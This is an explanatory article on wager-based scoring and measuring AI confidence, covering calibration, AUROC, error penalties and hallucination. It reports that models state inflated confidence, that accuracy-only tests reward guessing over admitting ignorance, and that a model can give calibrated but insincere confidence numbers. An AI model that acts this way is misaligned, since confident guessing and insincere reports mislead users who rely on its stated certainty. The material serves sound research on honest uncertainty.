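# Wager-based scoring as a way to elicit honest confidence from AI systems

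## Confidence, calibration and what a model can have at stake

Wager-based scoring is a way of finding out how sure an AI system is of its own answers. A tester can simply ask a language model (the kind of program that runs chatbots) to state its confidence as a number. Wager-based scoring also attaches a stake to the answer, such as points, play money or a reward during training, so that it penalizes unjustified confidence. The idea is older than AI. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey tied degrees of belief to the bets a person would accept, and weather forecasters have had a formula for scoring stated probabilities since 1950.

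People now ask AI models legal and medical questions, and the models often sound as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that two models with 90% accuracy are not interchangeable. If one of them shows low confidence on its errors, its users know which answers to check.

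Suppose someone asks a model who directed *Fight Club*, and it answers that David Fincher did and that it is 90% sure. The answer is right, but that doesn't show whether the 90% was honest. A model that was only 55% sure would also be right fairly often, and so might a model that puts "90%" after everything it writes. To judge the number, we could compare it with the model's own state or with its track record. The model's state is how strongly it leans towards Fincher internally, or acts as if Fincher were the answer. Its track record is the share of all its "90%" answers that are right.

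### Sincere reports and calibrated reports

A confidence report is sincere when the stated number matches the model's own state, and calibrated when the number matches the model's track record. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call this kind of sincerity "faithful uncertainty" in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*.

A model's confidence reports can be sincere without being calibrated, and the reverse. Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of its answers about film directors, says 90% each time, and is right on 60% of them. Its reports are sincere but badly calibrated. Yona and colleagues call errors "honest mistakes" when the model really is confident in the wrong answer. Now suppose another model is 99% confident in its answers but says "about 60%" because careful people in its training text say that about film trivia. If it is right on 60% of the questions,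 its reports are perfectly calibrated but insincere. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) noted this loophole in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, where they pointed out that a model can be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it does not share.

Definitions of honesty differ on whether they require calibration as well as sincerity. Lin and colleagues define an honest model as one that can communicate whatever it represents internally and does not misrepresent it, which is sincerity. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) says a system should evaluate its confidence both accurately and faithfully, so it requires calibration as well. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, tells the assistant to be forthright about its knowledge and confidence, which is closer to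 sincerity.

Checking calibration requires an answer key, while checking sincerity requires a second measurement, of the model's internal confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) defines a score equal to 1 minus the average gap between expressed and internal confidence across assertions. A model that expresses 90% and 60% confidence in two answers, when its internal confidence is 70% and 60%, scores 0.9 whether or not the answers are true. According to *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), training for calibration also requires labels of right and wrong and may discard the model's original beliefs, while training for faithful reports only brings out uncertainty that the model already has.

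This matters for wagers because a wager is scored against the answer key. The points depend on whether Fincher directed the film, not on whether the model reported its own state. So a stake can reward calibration directly, but sincerity only indirectly. If the model's internal probability is its best guess, then under a suitable scoring formula, reporting that probability is also the way to score well.

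All of this assumes that the model has an internal probability to report. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) find this plausible but unproven. They argue that models carry information about which statements are true, but that this information need not take the form of a belief, let alone one with a number attached. They also note that "degree of confidence" can mean either a mental state that causes behaviour or a quantity that an observer infers from consistent choices.

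Bets suit the choice-based reading of confidence. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) follow Ramsey and treat confidence in an answer as the fair price of a contract that pays $1 if the answer is right, so 90% confidence corresponds to a price of 90 cents. These prices can also be used to test whether a model's confidence levels are consistent. A model that would pay 70 cents for a contract on Fincher and 60 cents for one on Quentin Tarantino would spend $1.30 on a pair that can pay out at most $1, so its two confidence levels cannot belong to one set of probabilities.

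### Ten answers, scored

Suppose a model answers ten questions and attaches a confidence to each.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right |
| 2 | 90% | right |
| 3 | 90% | right |
| 4 | 90% | right |
| 5 | 90% | wrong |
| 6 | 60% | right |
| 7 | 60% | right |
| 8 | 60% | wrong |
| 9 | 60% | wrong |
| 10 | 60% | wrong |

A model is calibrated if a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are right. This model is overconfident, since it was right on four out of five answers (80%) when its confidence was 90%, and on two out of five (40%) when its confidence was 60%.

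Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into one number. Take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, weight each gap by the group's share of the answers, and add them up:

ECE = (5/10) × |0.80 − 0.90| + (5/10) × |0.40 − 0.60| = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15

Discrimination, a separate property, is the extent to which a model gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. For example, six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. In 12 pairs the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one 60%, in 10 the two are tied, and in the remaining 2 the wrong answer has higher confidence. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5)/24,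 or about 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

If the model instead gives 60% for all ten answers, its ECE is zero because six of them are right. But all 24 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5 and a reader can't tell from the numbers which answers to trust. If the model keeps its two groups but gives 80% and 40% instead of 90% and 60%, the ECE is again zero, while the AUROC stays at 0.71 because the order of the answers has not changed.

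Matta and colleagues stress that calibration also depends on the set of questions. If answers 1 to 5 are about film and 6 to 10 about chemistry, the model that always says 60% is 20 points too low on film and 20 points too high on chemistry, and the two errors cancel in the total. Errors can also cancel within the groups used to measure calibration. Real confidences rarely take only two values, so researchers sort them into bins, and the ECE depends on where they set the boundaries. Ten answers are also far too few to show that a model is miscalibrated, since even a perfectly calibrated model that says 90% five times will get at least one wrong about 41% of the time.

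Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it depends only on how confidence scores rank the answers, while a person who reads "90%" needs such answers to be right 90% of the time. Yona and colleagues put discrimination first, arguing that a model without it can avoid errors only by also withholding many correct answers.

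### Four ways to measure confidence

The table used verbal confidence, the number or phrase a model gives when asked how confident it is. It is easy to collect and is what users see. How well it works has to be tested experimentally.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives 0.8 to "David" and then 0.95 to "Fincher", the probability of the whole answer is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Long answers get small products simply because they have more tokens, so researchers often take the geometric mean, here about 0.87. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists four such variants, so "the token probability" of an answer has no single agreed definition. Lin and colleagues describe a deeper problem, which is that these probabilities apply to wordings. A model may be certain about Fincher and still divide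 its probability among "Fincher", "David Fincher" and "It was David Fincher". Kadavath and colleagues avoid this with a measure called P(True), in which they show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability of "True".

A tester can also estimate confidence by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. In an example from Keeling and Street, a model that names Fincher in 95 of 100 trials has a confidence of about 95% in that answer, and one that names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Tarantino 25 times has a confidence of about 40% in Fincher. These estimates depend on temperature, a setting chosen by the user that controls how random the output is. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, then at temperature 0.5 they become 69% and 31%, and near zero the model gives the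 same answer every time. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1. Even then, Matta and colleagues note that equating randomness in sampling with uncertainty about the world is an assumption.

Finally, researchers can infer a model's confidence from its choices, without asking it for a number. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrows this method from research on animals, which cannot report their confidence but can opt out of a hard trial. In his Delegate Game, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate, and tries to maximize the team's correct answers. Ackerman avoids self-reports because, he argues, models have been trained on so much human writing that they can produce convincing introspection from memory. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also infers degrees of belief from actions,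 using a decision task in several framings.

A model's choice to answer or abstain (decline to answer) is less informative than a number, because it depends on both the model's internal confidence signal and the threshold its policy compares that signal with. A model that answers everything may be very confident, or it may have a very low threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) separate the two by measuring the model's confidence before giving it the option to abstain.

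### What a model can have at stake

A language model owns nothing, so it can't lose money on a bet as a person can. Researchers instead use "stake" for three different arrangements.

The simplest arrangement is a penalty that the tester announces in the prompt. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offer one point for a right answer and zero for abstaining, and vary the deduction for a wrong answer up to 100 points. Another is a running balance. After each question, a program marks the answer and writes the result into the conversation ("you have 40 points left"), so the model can read it before answering or betting again.

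In reward-based training, a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to text, so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model write an answer and a confidence. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between the confidence and that outcome. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, a wrong answer at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong answer at 10% scores −0.01. Under the more common reward of 1 or 0, the stated confidence doesn't affect the score, and a wild guess never scores lower than "I don't know".

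Only the training reward changes the weights, so it can work even on a model with no prior tendency to seek points. An announced penalty or a balance is only text. Nobody takes anything from the model when it errs, the same weights handle the next question, and a new conversation starts with no trace of the loss. Such text can change the model's behaviour only if the model already acts to raise a score that someone describes to it. This is plausible, since models learn from writing full of exams and games and developers train them to follow instructions. But it is an extra assumption, and it makes failures hard to interpret. If a model keeps answering under a very large penalty, it may lack a usable sense of its own confidence, it may have one but apply the wrong threshold, or the points may not influence it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge another possibility, that the model's true internal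 probability differs from the one it states and fits its decisions better.

The reward applies only during training. A user who later asks about *Fight Club* has no answer key and deducts no points, so any honesty the reward produced has to carry over to a setting without stakes.

### What evidence would answer the question

The central question is whether staking something on an answer yields more honest reports of uncertainty than asking for a number. The most direct evidence comes from comparing the same model's answers to the same questions with and without the stake. When the stake is a penalty described in the prompt, the two prompts differ only in their scoring instructions. When the stake is applied in training, two copies of the model are trained from the same starting weights, and only one has a confidence term in its reward, as in Damani and colleagues' design.

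Even then the comparison can mislead, because a stake may change the model's answers as well as its confidence. If the model skips the hard questions, the remaining answers will look better for reasons that have little to do with honest reporting. Lin and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by holding the answers fixed and scoring only the confidence.

Stakes should also be compared with plain confidence numbers that have been corrected for miscalibration. If a model gives 90% where it should give 80%, anyone with a record of its past answers can correct for that without stakes. Kumaran and colleagues similarly adjust token probabilities by fitting a correction on 1,000 questions and applying it to another 1,000, which preserves the ranking of the answers and therefore the AUROC. A lower ECE under stakes is thus fairly weak evidence for using them. A higher AUROC on the same answers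 is stronger evidence, since rescaling the old numbers could not have produced it.

Neither measure tests sincerity. Testing it requires comparing the reports with token probabilities or repeated samples, both with and without the stake. Suppose the stated confidence falls from 90% to 60% when the stake is added, while the model still names Fincher in 95 of 100 trials. The report may have become better calibrated, but judged by the repeated samples, it has moved away from the model's own state.

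## Asking a model how sure it is

The simplest way to learn a model's confidence is to ask for it. This adds a few words to the prompt, so a wager is worth using only if it works better. In 2023 Tian and colleagues reported that the confidence a chat model stated as a number was often better calibrated than its token probabilities. Matta and colleagues tested a more recent model on harder factual questions and did not find the good calibration reported in the earlier work.

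### Three ways to ask

Most testers ask the model for a percentage. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tells the model it is answering trivia questions and adds: "After your answer, state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100." *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also explains what the numbers mean. In its prompt for four-option questions, 100 means certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess.

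When asked how sure it is, a model usually replies with one of a few round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its confidence reports. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and 85% of those answers were right. A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than 0 to 100 for every model. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 didn't help, because the models kept giving numbers near the top.

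A second kind of prompt replaces the number with a ten-step verbal scale, from "No chance" (under 10%) to "Almost certain" (over 90%). In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) got usable reports from Google's open model Gemma 3 27B with a scale of this kind, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. When Cacioli tried a ten-step scale on seven smaller models, five of them nearly stopped answering the questions, and their accuracy fell from at least 59% with the percentage prompt to below 5%. The order of the text may be the cause. Cacioli's system prompt asks how likely "the answer above" is to be correct, but it comes before the question. In the Gemma experiment, an answer did come before the request for confidence.

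That experiment used a second pass, in which a new prompt showed the model its answer and asked for its confidence. A second pass requires another call, but it prevents the request for confidence from affecting the answer. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found such an effect: when models had to include an expression of confidence in their answers, even their token probabilities became less well calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.28 instead of 0.11.

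Models sometimes fail to give a usable confidence number. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five versions of each task prompt (a paraphrase, a different order, three worked examples, a changed format and an implicit framing). A second pass asked for confidence. After the paraphrased prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable number in 0.2% of cases on film-review sentiment, 0.6% on news topics and 4.6% on sentence pairs. With three of the other prompts, it did so in 29% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. A tester who averaged over prompts would see a rate of 60% to 70% and might not notice that one prompt had failed almost completely.

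How a tester treats the missing numbers also affects the result. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, failed to give a usable answer on about 19% of their questions. Many of the refusals in the benchmark occurred because the models declined to reproduce words from copyrighted books, not because they were uncertain.

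### Small models and other languages

Small models tend to report near-certainty whatever they are asked. Cacioli preregistered his predictions, then put 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95 or higher, although the models were right only 59% to 76% of the time. Two of the models never stated a confidence below 50. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, so the few lower numbers carried some information, but a user who gets the same number on nearly every question can't do much with it. Cacioli used one short prompt and always took the model's most probable output, so a richer prompt might elicit more informative confidences.

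Karmakar and Chatterjee found the largest errors on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions with ten options each. Their five main models answered 16% to 29% of them correctly. Average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than the average token probability. For Llama-3.2-3B, the ECE was 0.085 with token probabilities and 0.625 with stated numbers. The token probabilities therefore reflected uncertainty that the stated numbers did not. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal did not remove the overconfidence in any model. On easier tasks, token probabilities and stated numbers performed similarly, and the stated numbers were sometimes better.

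Terranova and colleagues compared four measures of confidence in seven languages, using 23 model variants of up to 32 billion parameters and 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten repeated samples, confidence expressed in words ("probably", "I am fairly sure"), and confidence stated as a number. To score the worded answers, they had native speakers judge how confident such phrases sound. Japanese speakers heard less confidence in strong expressions than speakers of most of the other languages did. Calibration was best in English, though its lead over French was not statistically significant.

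Multiple-choice questions favour token probabilities because the answer is a single letter. When Terranova and colleagues removed the options and let some of the models answer freely, worded confidence was better calibrated than token probability, but both were very poor, with ECEs of 0.49 and 0.54 respectively.

### Frontier models in late 2026

The largest models do much better, but their calibration depends heavily on the task. ConfidenceBench covers 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which now have successors. Some of its 200 unpublished questions could only be answered by someone who was there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The benchmark uses the Brier score, where lower is better and random guessing with 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with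 internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so these differences are partly due to how much the models know.

In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, one by 29 points, while the leading models tested in July were nearly calibrated. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models 41 finance and insurance questions to answer from a folder of documents. GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence, and about 82% of its answers were correct. Of these studies, the one on research mathematics found the greatest overconfidence. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know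 What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its average estimate was 61.7%, and it settled 9 (10.3%).

| Model | Task | Average stated confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Spotting AI-generated portraits | −5.7 points |
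| GPT-5.6 Sol | Spotting AI-generated portraits | +0.1 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | Finance questions, relevant documents only (answers with 90% confidence or more) | −0.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Finance questions, relevant documents only | +15.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Settling open conjectures | +51.4 points |

Two of these gaps are probably overstated. Sánchez's grading program rejected some correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". When the full folder was available, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more, but a provisional regrading lowered this to about half. In the mathematics study, the model chose the problems by its own estimates, and the highest estimates tend to include those that are too high. It was also forecasting work it had not yet done, which is harder than judging a finished answer. Still,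 neither point comes close to explaining a 51-point gap.

The newer GPT-6 models are still overconfident. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when GPT-6 Sol judged whether texts contained made-up claims, its average confidence was 16 points higher than its accuracy. Among the specialised judging models in the same comparison, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model for 15%. A company that finds a model well calibrated on one kind of question therefore can't assume it will be well calibrated on another.

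On some tasks, a model's stated confidence barely predicts which of its answers are right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on attributing texts to authors. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave slightly higher confidence when it was wrong.

### Where the number comes from

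A model could work out its confidence when the prompt asks for it, or it could form an estimate while answering and retrieve it later. Kumaran and colleagues tested which of these happens in Gemma 3 27B by examining its activations, the internal values a language model computes for each token. A token's activations can depend only on that token and the ones before it. In their prompt, a line break follows the answer, the request for confidence comes later, and the prompt ends with a colon, after which the model writes its confidence. Activations at the line break can't depend on the request, so if they already contain a confidence estimate, the model must have formed it without being asked.

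The activations at the line break do seem to carry a confidence signal. When the researchers pushed them in a "high confidence" direction, the model's stated confidence rose, and pushing them the opposite way lowered it. The same change one token later had no effect. The researchers also copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The model's stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer had not changed.

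Kumaran and colleagues then cut connections between tokens. Preventing the final colon from drawing on the question and answer changed the model's report in about 10% of cases, no more than a control cut did. Preventing it from drawing on the line break changed the report in about 21%. So the model mostly retrieves an estimate it has already made. The effects are partial, and the researchers regard retrieval as the main route in the settings they studied, not the only one. On this account, a stake that the tester first mentions after the answer could change how the model reports its estimate but not the estimate itself, unless the model thinks the question through again.

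The model's stated confidence reflects more than token probability. Six measures based on token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. However, token probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71.

### Why rewarding only correct answers inflates confidence

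Developers now train most reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that this reward can lead a model to put most of its probability on a single output.

Suppose a model gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another 40%, and these chances are accurate. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, sampling the answers in those proportions scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while always giving the first answer scores 0.60. Training therefore pushes the probability of producing the first answer towards 100%, although its chance of being right is still 60%. Confidence estimated from token probabilities or repeated samples will then be close to 100%.

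*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, through this kind of training. The model's confidence rose from an average of about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell to about a sixth of its original value. Although the model became more accurate, a measure of its overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

The effect on verbal confidence is less direct, since token probability explains little of it. But because the reward ignores the stated number, training never corrects a "99%" after a wrong answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that rewarding correctness does not produce calibration, which needs its own training. However, training after the first stage doesn't always make verbal confidence worse. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, improved the calibration of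 stated confidence but harmed that of token probabilities. The July 2026 results on portraits also show that heavily trained models can be close to calibrated on some tasks.

### Calibrated but incoherent

Even a perfectly calibrated model may report confidence levels that are inconsistent with each other. Matta and colleagues test for this with pairs of questions in which one contains the other. Answering "Where was the director of *Fight Club* born?" requires identifying the director and then his birthplace. "Where was David Fincher born?" requires only the birthplace. A model that gets the longer question right also gets the shorter one right, so it should never be more confident about the longer one.

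Suppose a model answers ten such pairs about film and ten about geography:

| Questions | Stated confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 longer film questions | 70% | 5 |
| 10 shorter film questions | 50% | 6 |
| 10 longer geography questions | 50% | 4 |
| 10 shorter geography questions | 70% | 9 |

Of the 20 answers given with 70% confidence, 14 (70%) are right, and of the 20 given with 50% confidence, 10 are right. The ECE is zero, and the confidence scores partly separate right answers from wrong ones. Yet on every film pair, the model is more confident about the longer question than about the shorter one it contains. A bettor could exploit this by buying a 50-cent contract on the shorter question from the model and selling it a 70-cent contract on the longer one. The bettor gains 20 cents immediately and can never owe more on the second contract than the first pays.

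Matta and colleagues ran this test on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. When they measured confidence by agreement among 16 samples, 31% of pairs were in the wrong order. This may mean that the model's beliefs are inconsistent, or only that sampling is a poor measure of them. The rate was far lower with verbal confidence, but this was because the model said it was nearly certain of almost everything, and two numbers near 100% can hardly be in the wrong order. The problem showed up in a different test, which added up the model's stated confidences in all the different answers to one question. The total should be 1, but it was off by about 5 on average.

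Matta, Naphade and Zou call the set of tests CoherenceBench in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, a companion version of this work at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. They also train a model with a penalty for confidences that a bettor could exploit, and report that this made the model more coherent than training on the Brier score did.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that coherence tests need no answer key. A tester can therefore run them on forecasts or open research questions, where calibration can't be measured yet. Coherence tests are a useful supplement to calibration tests but can't replace them, because a model can be perfectly coherent and badly wrong, for example by giving 95% to one false answer and 5% to all the others together.

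### What verbal confidence is good for

Despite this record, the case for asking the model is strong. Asking takes one or two calls, while repeated sampling takes ten or more. It also works on commercial models whose developers don't reveal token probabilities, and on long answers, where those probabilities partly depend on how the answer is worded.

Badly calibrated confidence can still be useful for ranking answers. In Dai and Wang's tests, GPT-5.2's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.88 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's had 0.79. Even in the mathematics study, where the probabilities were far too high, the AUROC was 0.71. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given a probability of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes those rates are rough, but a mathematician with limited time would do better to start with the conjectures the model rated highest.

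How much a wager could improve a model's stated confidence depends on how much information that number leaves out. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) measured this in Gemma 3 4B, a small model that gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance. The spread of probability over its first answer token gave 0.701, and a simple classifier trained on its activations gave 0.805. Training can bring some of that information into the stated number, but a wager in the prompt would have to do so without changing the weights.

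## Tests that charge for wrong answers and allow "I don't know"

In the simplest wager, a model can either answer and risk losing points or say "I don't know" and keep its current score. The model never states its confidence as a number, but if it is trying to score well, its choice shows whether its confidence is above or below a threshold that the penalty sets.

### The threshold that a penalty sets

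Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts L points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p − L(1 − p).

Answering beats abstaining when the expected score from answering is above zero, which happens when p is greater than the confidence threshold, t = L/(1 + L). To set a particular threshold, a tester can make the penalty L = t/(1 − t).

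| Threshold t | Penalty L | Average score at p = 60% | At p = 80% | At p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) suggests thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, but lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75. The paper's own formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 would set the threshold at about 0.67. The later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), uses 3.

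Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and an error earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right earns p on average, while abstaining always earns 0.75, so the threshold for answering is again 75%. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, which are the scores in the penalty version. Kalai and colleagues use partial credit in their main experiment because they find it easier to understand. A small trial with the penalty wording gave similar results.

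Kalai and colleagues list tests that penalize wrong answers or used to, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. A small penalty is enough to discourage blind guessing. On a question with five options, a blind guess is right 20% of the time, so deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer makes it worth nothing on average, though a student who can rule out one option still gains on average by guessing.

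A model that misjudges its confidence loses little when its chance of being right is near the threshold, and more when it is further away. The average gain from answering instead of abstaining is (p − t)/(1 − t), where p is the chance of being right and t is the threshold. If a model answers when p is five percentage points below t, it loses an average of 0.1 points with a penalty of 1 and 0.5 points with a penalty of 9.

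### Coverage and risk

Error penalties are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues cite C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections in machine recognition. Researchers now use the term "selective prediction" for systems that answer only when they are confident enough. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied its theory in 2010, and Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks in 2017.

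A tester can describe such a system by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. If the tester lowers the confidence cutoff for answering, coverage goes up and risk usually does too. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible cutoff gives the risk-coverage curve.

Suppose a model answers ten questions with confidence levels of 97%, 88%, 85%, 82%, 80%, 78%, 70%, 65%, 60% and 30%, and the answers at 82%, 65% and 30% are wrong. The table shows four points on the model's curve, with the total score at each cutoff under three penalties.

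| Answer only if confidence is above | Coverage | Risk | Score if L = 1 | Score if L = 3 | Score if L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 30% | 4 | −2 | −20 |
| 50% | 90% | 22% | **5** | 1 | −11 |
| 75% | 60% | 17% | 4 | **2** | −4 |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 1 | 1 | **1** |

Because the model is roughly calibrated, its best cutoff under each penalty is the threshold that the penalty sets. If it halved all its confidences, the order of the answers would stay the same, and so would the risk-coverage curve. But its highest confidence would be 48.5%, below the 50% threshold set by a penalty of 1, so it would abstain on every question and score 0 instead of 5. The curve depends on accuracy and discrimination, while a penalty test also depends on whether the model's confidence falls on the correct side of the threshold.

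### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models count only right answers. An error and an "I don't know" both score zero, so L and the threshold are both zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the preprint for general readers, gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. Guessing September 10 gives it a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while admitting ignorance gives it none. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, because whatever the model believes, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

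Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. Their account begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as a private person's birthday, follow no pattern, so the model can't infer them from other facts. The researchers show that, under simplifying assumptions, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors and includes many admissions of ignorance.

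Later training could teach the model to abstain on those questions. But developers use test scores to choose their data, methods and the models they release. If two models are otherwise identical but one guesses where the other abstains, the one that guesses gets the higher accuracy.

Two OpenAI models rank differently on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, depending on whether errors are penalized. When Kalai and colleagues ran the test, the older o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0%. But o4-mini also got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong and declined to answer 63.2%. With one point added for each right answer and one subtracted for each error, o4-mini would score −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8.

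"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten evaluations from influential leaderboards to find out how common accuracy-only grading is. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests on a 10-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains hallucinations, so a guess may score higher there too. Ten is a small sample, and most of the leaderboard checks date from June 2025. But choosing influential tests suits the argument, because developers have the most reason to raise their scores on them.

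Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues don't accept this as a substitute. A model that answered every question wrong with 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score, but its users would still get only false answers, and some would ignore the stated confidence.

The proof that guessing raises expected scores under accuracy-only grading is solid, but it is harder to establish how much of today's guessing that grading has caused. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below an older model on SimpleQA accuracy, so leaderboard pressure evidently isn't the only influence on which models get released.

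Kalai and colleagues argue that better models and web search can't push accuracy to 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find. They add that an accuracy test still rewards a guess whenever the search fails. They also argue that a few more tests designed to detect hallucinations can't outweigh the many that penalize abstention, so the main tests themselves have to change.

### Stating the penalty in the question

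Kalai and colleagues propose adding an error penalty to existing tests and informing the model of it. They call a question "open rubric" if the prompt makes clear how the test scores errors and abstentions. For instance, the prompt for a software test could state that a wrong repair loses 3 points, so the model should submit a repair only if it is more than 75% sure that the repair works.

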